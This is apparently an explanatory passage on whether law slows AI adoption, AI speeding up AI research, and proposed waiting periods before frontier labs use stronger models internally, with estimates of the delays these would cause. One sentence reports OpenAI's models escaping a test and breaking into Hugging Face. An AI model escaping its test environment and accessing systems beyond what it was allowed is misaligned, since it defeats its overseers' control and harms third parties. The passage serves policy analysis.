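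Kapoor and colleagues took up this problem in November 2026. They still expect people and organizations to set the pace, but they count resistance to self-driving cars and bans on AI legal advice as obstacles to progress. They think people who find a bottleneck should ask whether to widen it. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the framework holds unless a break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, makes the future unlike the past.

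Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu asked in their 2023 paper *Explosive growth from AI automation* whether AI could raise world economic growth roughly tenfold, to about 30 percent a year. They reviewed nine objections and thought most were unlikely to be decisive, but they considered the strength of regulation one of the main uncertainties.

Growth that fast would put great pressure on any country that refused it. If one economy grew by 30 percent a year and another by 3 percent, the first would grow about tenfold relative to the second within a decade. But if AI raised growth only from 3 to 4 percent, the gap after a decade would be about 10 percent, which a government could more easily ignore. Competition may therefore do little to remove barriers until AI has transformed at least one economy.

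*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes how the barriers might then fall. In the scenario, the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI systems can build up a robot workforce without the usual red tape. This is plausible for factories, because their products can leave the zone. A zone would do much less for a patient or litigant who lives outside it and still needs a local doctor's or lawyer's signature. A government can also compete in AI without loosening every rule. China, for example, bans automatic prescriptions.

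In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and the one in *AI 2027*. Experts still disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that economists are divided over whether new jobs will make up for those that AI automates.

### Is the law really the cause?

Few studies separate law from the other reasons a hospital or firm fails to use AI, though people often blame the law. Yu and Talwalkar surveyed ten earlier papers on why organizations do or don't adopt AI. Problems with the quality or availability of data appeared in all ten. Data governance and regulation appeared in five, but the problem was a lack of suitable rules. Some organizations may therefore want more law, because with clear rules they would know what they can safely do.

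Chappidi and Singh studied why organizations abandon AI systems, using published work, a database of AI incidents and a survey of practitioners. One of their six categories of causes is legal and regulatory concerns, which includes both rules that a system would break and a lack of guidance from regulators. Repealing a rule would help only the projects that stopped because they would break it.

Employment data allow a rougher test of whether licensing is the main thing holding AI back. If it were, AI's effects should be largest in jobs where AI is capable and licences are rare. Computer and mathematical jobs fit that description best. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* used language models to rate 99,157 small pieces of work, and compared the ratings with US employment from early 2023 to mid-2026. Total employment did not fall in the occupations where AI's abilities grew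 most, but the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 percent for each 12-point rise on a 100-point scale of exposure to AI. Most of that decline came from office and customer service jobs, and technical jobs contributed little.

The paper does not claim that AI caused the decline. Changes in remote work explain almost none of it, but how common remote work is in each occupation may explain up to about half. Employment is also an imperfect measure, because cheaper programming can lead customers to order more software. Still, the results suggest that AI will not necessarily replace people quickly just because an occupation is unlicensed.

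Narayanan makes a similar point about programming. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they still need engineers, and they release software only moderately faster. The benefits for users are unclear. Almost none of this work needs a licence, so other bottlenecks, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works, must explain the modest gain.

One rating in the employment study measures whether people keep an advantage in a task because of physical presence, trust, legal authority or expert judgment. It combines all four into a single score, which makes the effect of law hard to isolate. A better test would compare similar places with different rules. Texas, for example, has exempted legal software from its ban on the unauthorized practice of law since 1999. If such bans were the main obstacle elsewhere, Texans without lawyers should use the software much more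 than people in comparable states.

### Research that needs no permission

Most formal barriers apply when AI's work reaches a patient, a court, a road or a customer. An AI company that uses its own model to write training code faces almost none of them, because its engineers don't need licences and it doesn't need anyone outside the company to accept the result.

One exception is California's SB 53, signed in 2025, which requires the largest developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the state, but doesn't require them to get approval. Research also needs computing power, so export controls on chips and local opposition to data centers can slow it indirectly.

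AI already seems to be speeding up this research. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a November 2026 report that Anthropic commissioned from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved in one year by as much as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI's help with writing code. By that estimate, Anthropic would have made about 1.2 years' worth of progress without the help.

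METR itself called the estimate very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. Higher benchmark scores are also easier to produce than good research. When Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents write papers on open-ended research questions, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. But AI can speed up a laboratory's work long before it is able to run the laboratory on its own.

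If the pace of AI progress has doubled, regulators will find it harder to keep up. By the end of a 12-month pilot like Utah's, the newest models would be as far ahead of the tested model as they would once have been after two years. Slow approval of AI for use outside the laboratory also doesn't prevent accidents inside it, such as when OpenAI's models got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face.

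### A waiting period for stronger models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a law that would regulate frontier models inside the companies that develop them. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would also have to accept outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

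The law would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to improve the abilities of future models. A government agency could extend the wait. Meanwhile, researchers could keep using the previous model, and the wording seems to let them use the new one for safety research. The line between permitted and prohibited uses would be hard to enforce, because the same model might be used both to fix security flaws and to speed up training software.

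Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that this is much shorter than Amodei himself recommended, and describes the difference as a sign of pressure from competitors and investors.

Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, estimated how much delay the waits would cause in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He assumed that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every improved model. Gould and Bostock (2026) separately calculated the delay for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

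| Estimated delay to | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days' wait) |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days' wait) |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

The two sets of estimates are fairly close, but they don't confirm each other because both come from models built by Lifland's organization, the AI Futures Project. The total delay is between the length of one wait and the sum of all the waits, because each new generation of models has its own wait, but research continues in the meantime with a model that is only slightly worse. With six generations, for example, 14-day waits would add up to an 84-day delay if research stopped completely during each one.

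Anthropic also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Amodei called this delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Lifland estimates from his model that the postponement delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Both can be right because a company may lose its lead by waiting six weeks, while its researchers keep improving methods they can use in the later run.

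Several critics think the waits are far too short. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposal would not provide that much time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China.

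Amodei rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes a June report in which Anthropic itself called for international limits. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that Elon Musk would never agree to one. Musk did respond favorably to Amodei's September essay, but that is weak evidence that he would delay a model.

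Others distrust the proposal because it comes from Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that by racing, the company pushes its rivals to race too. These are good reasons not to rely on voluntary waits, but they are much weaker objections to a law that an independent agency enforces, especially since Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules and doesn't want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits.

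Narayanan and Kapoor warned in 2025 that drastic measures against superintelligence would do great harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology. A waiting period is much milder, and Narayanan now considers a fully automated research loop a better target for regulation than the amount of computing used to train a model. If he is right that people will remain the bottleneck in research, a 60-day wait would slow the laboratories only a little, because the new model would not have sped them up much.
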